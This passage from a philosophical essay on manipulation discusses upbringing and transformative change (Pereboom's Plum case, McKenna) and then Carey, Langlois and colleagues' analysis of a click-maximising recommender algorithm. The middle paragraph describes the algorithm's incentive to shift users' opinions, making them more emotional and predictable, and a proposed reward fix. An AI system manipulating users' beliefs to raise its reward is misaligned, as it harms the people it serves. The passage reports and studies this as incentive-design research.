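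Upbringing is a harder case, because it shapes what a person counts as a good reason. In Pereboom's third case, Plum responds to selfish reasons because his community taught him to, and a kinder community would have taught him to respond to different ones. We could judge the teaching by the standards he ends up with, but successful indoctrination would easily pass that test. The standards he had beforehand give no clear answer, because a small child has too few. Adults can change just as deeply without anyone manipulating them. McKenna points to people who become parents or convert to a religion and report a transformation they did not foresee or control.

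The aims of whoever exerts the influence provide some further evidence. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) analyse a social media algorithm that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Posts affect users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the algorithm may have an incentive to change what people think, for example by making them more emotional and so easier to predict. Carey and colleagues see little prospect of stopping posts from affecting opinions. They suggest rewarding the algorithm for the clicks it would be expected to get if users kept their original opinions. The algorithm would then gain nothing by changing users' opinions, though it might still do so by accident.

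That would stop the algorithm from steering users' opinions for the sake of clicks, but an incentive to change minds isn't always a sign of manipulation, since a good teacher has one too. One test is whether the teacher would still have pressed her view on a pupil who had found a sound objection to it. This is a fair test with an older pupil, but a four-year-old can't yet tell a sound objection from a bad one, and whoever teaches him to tell the difference will also influence which objections he finds convincing.
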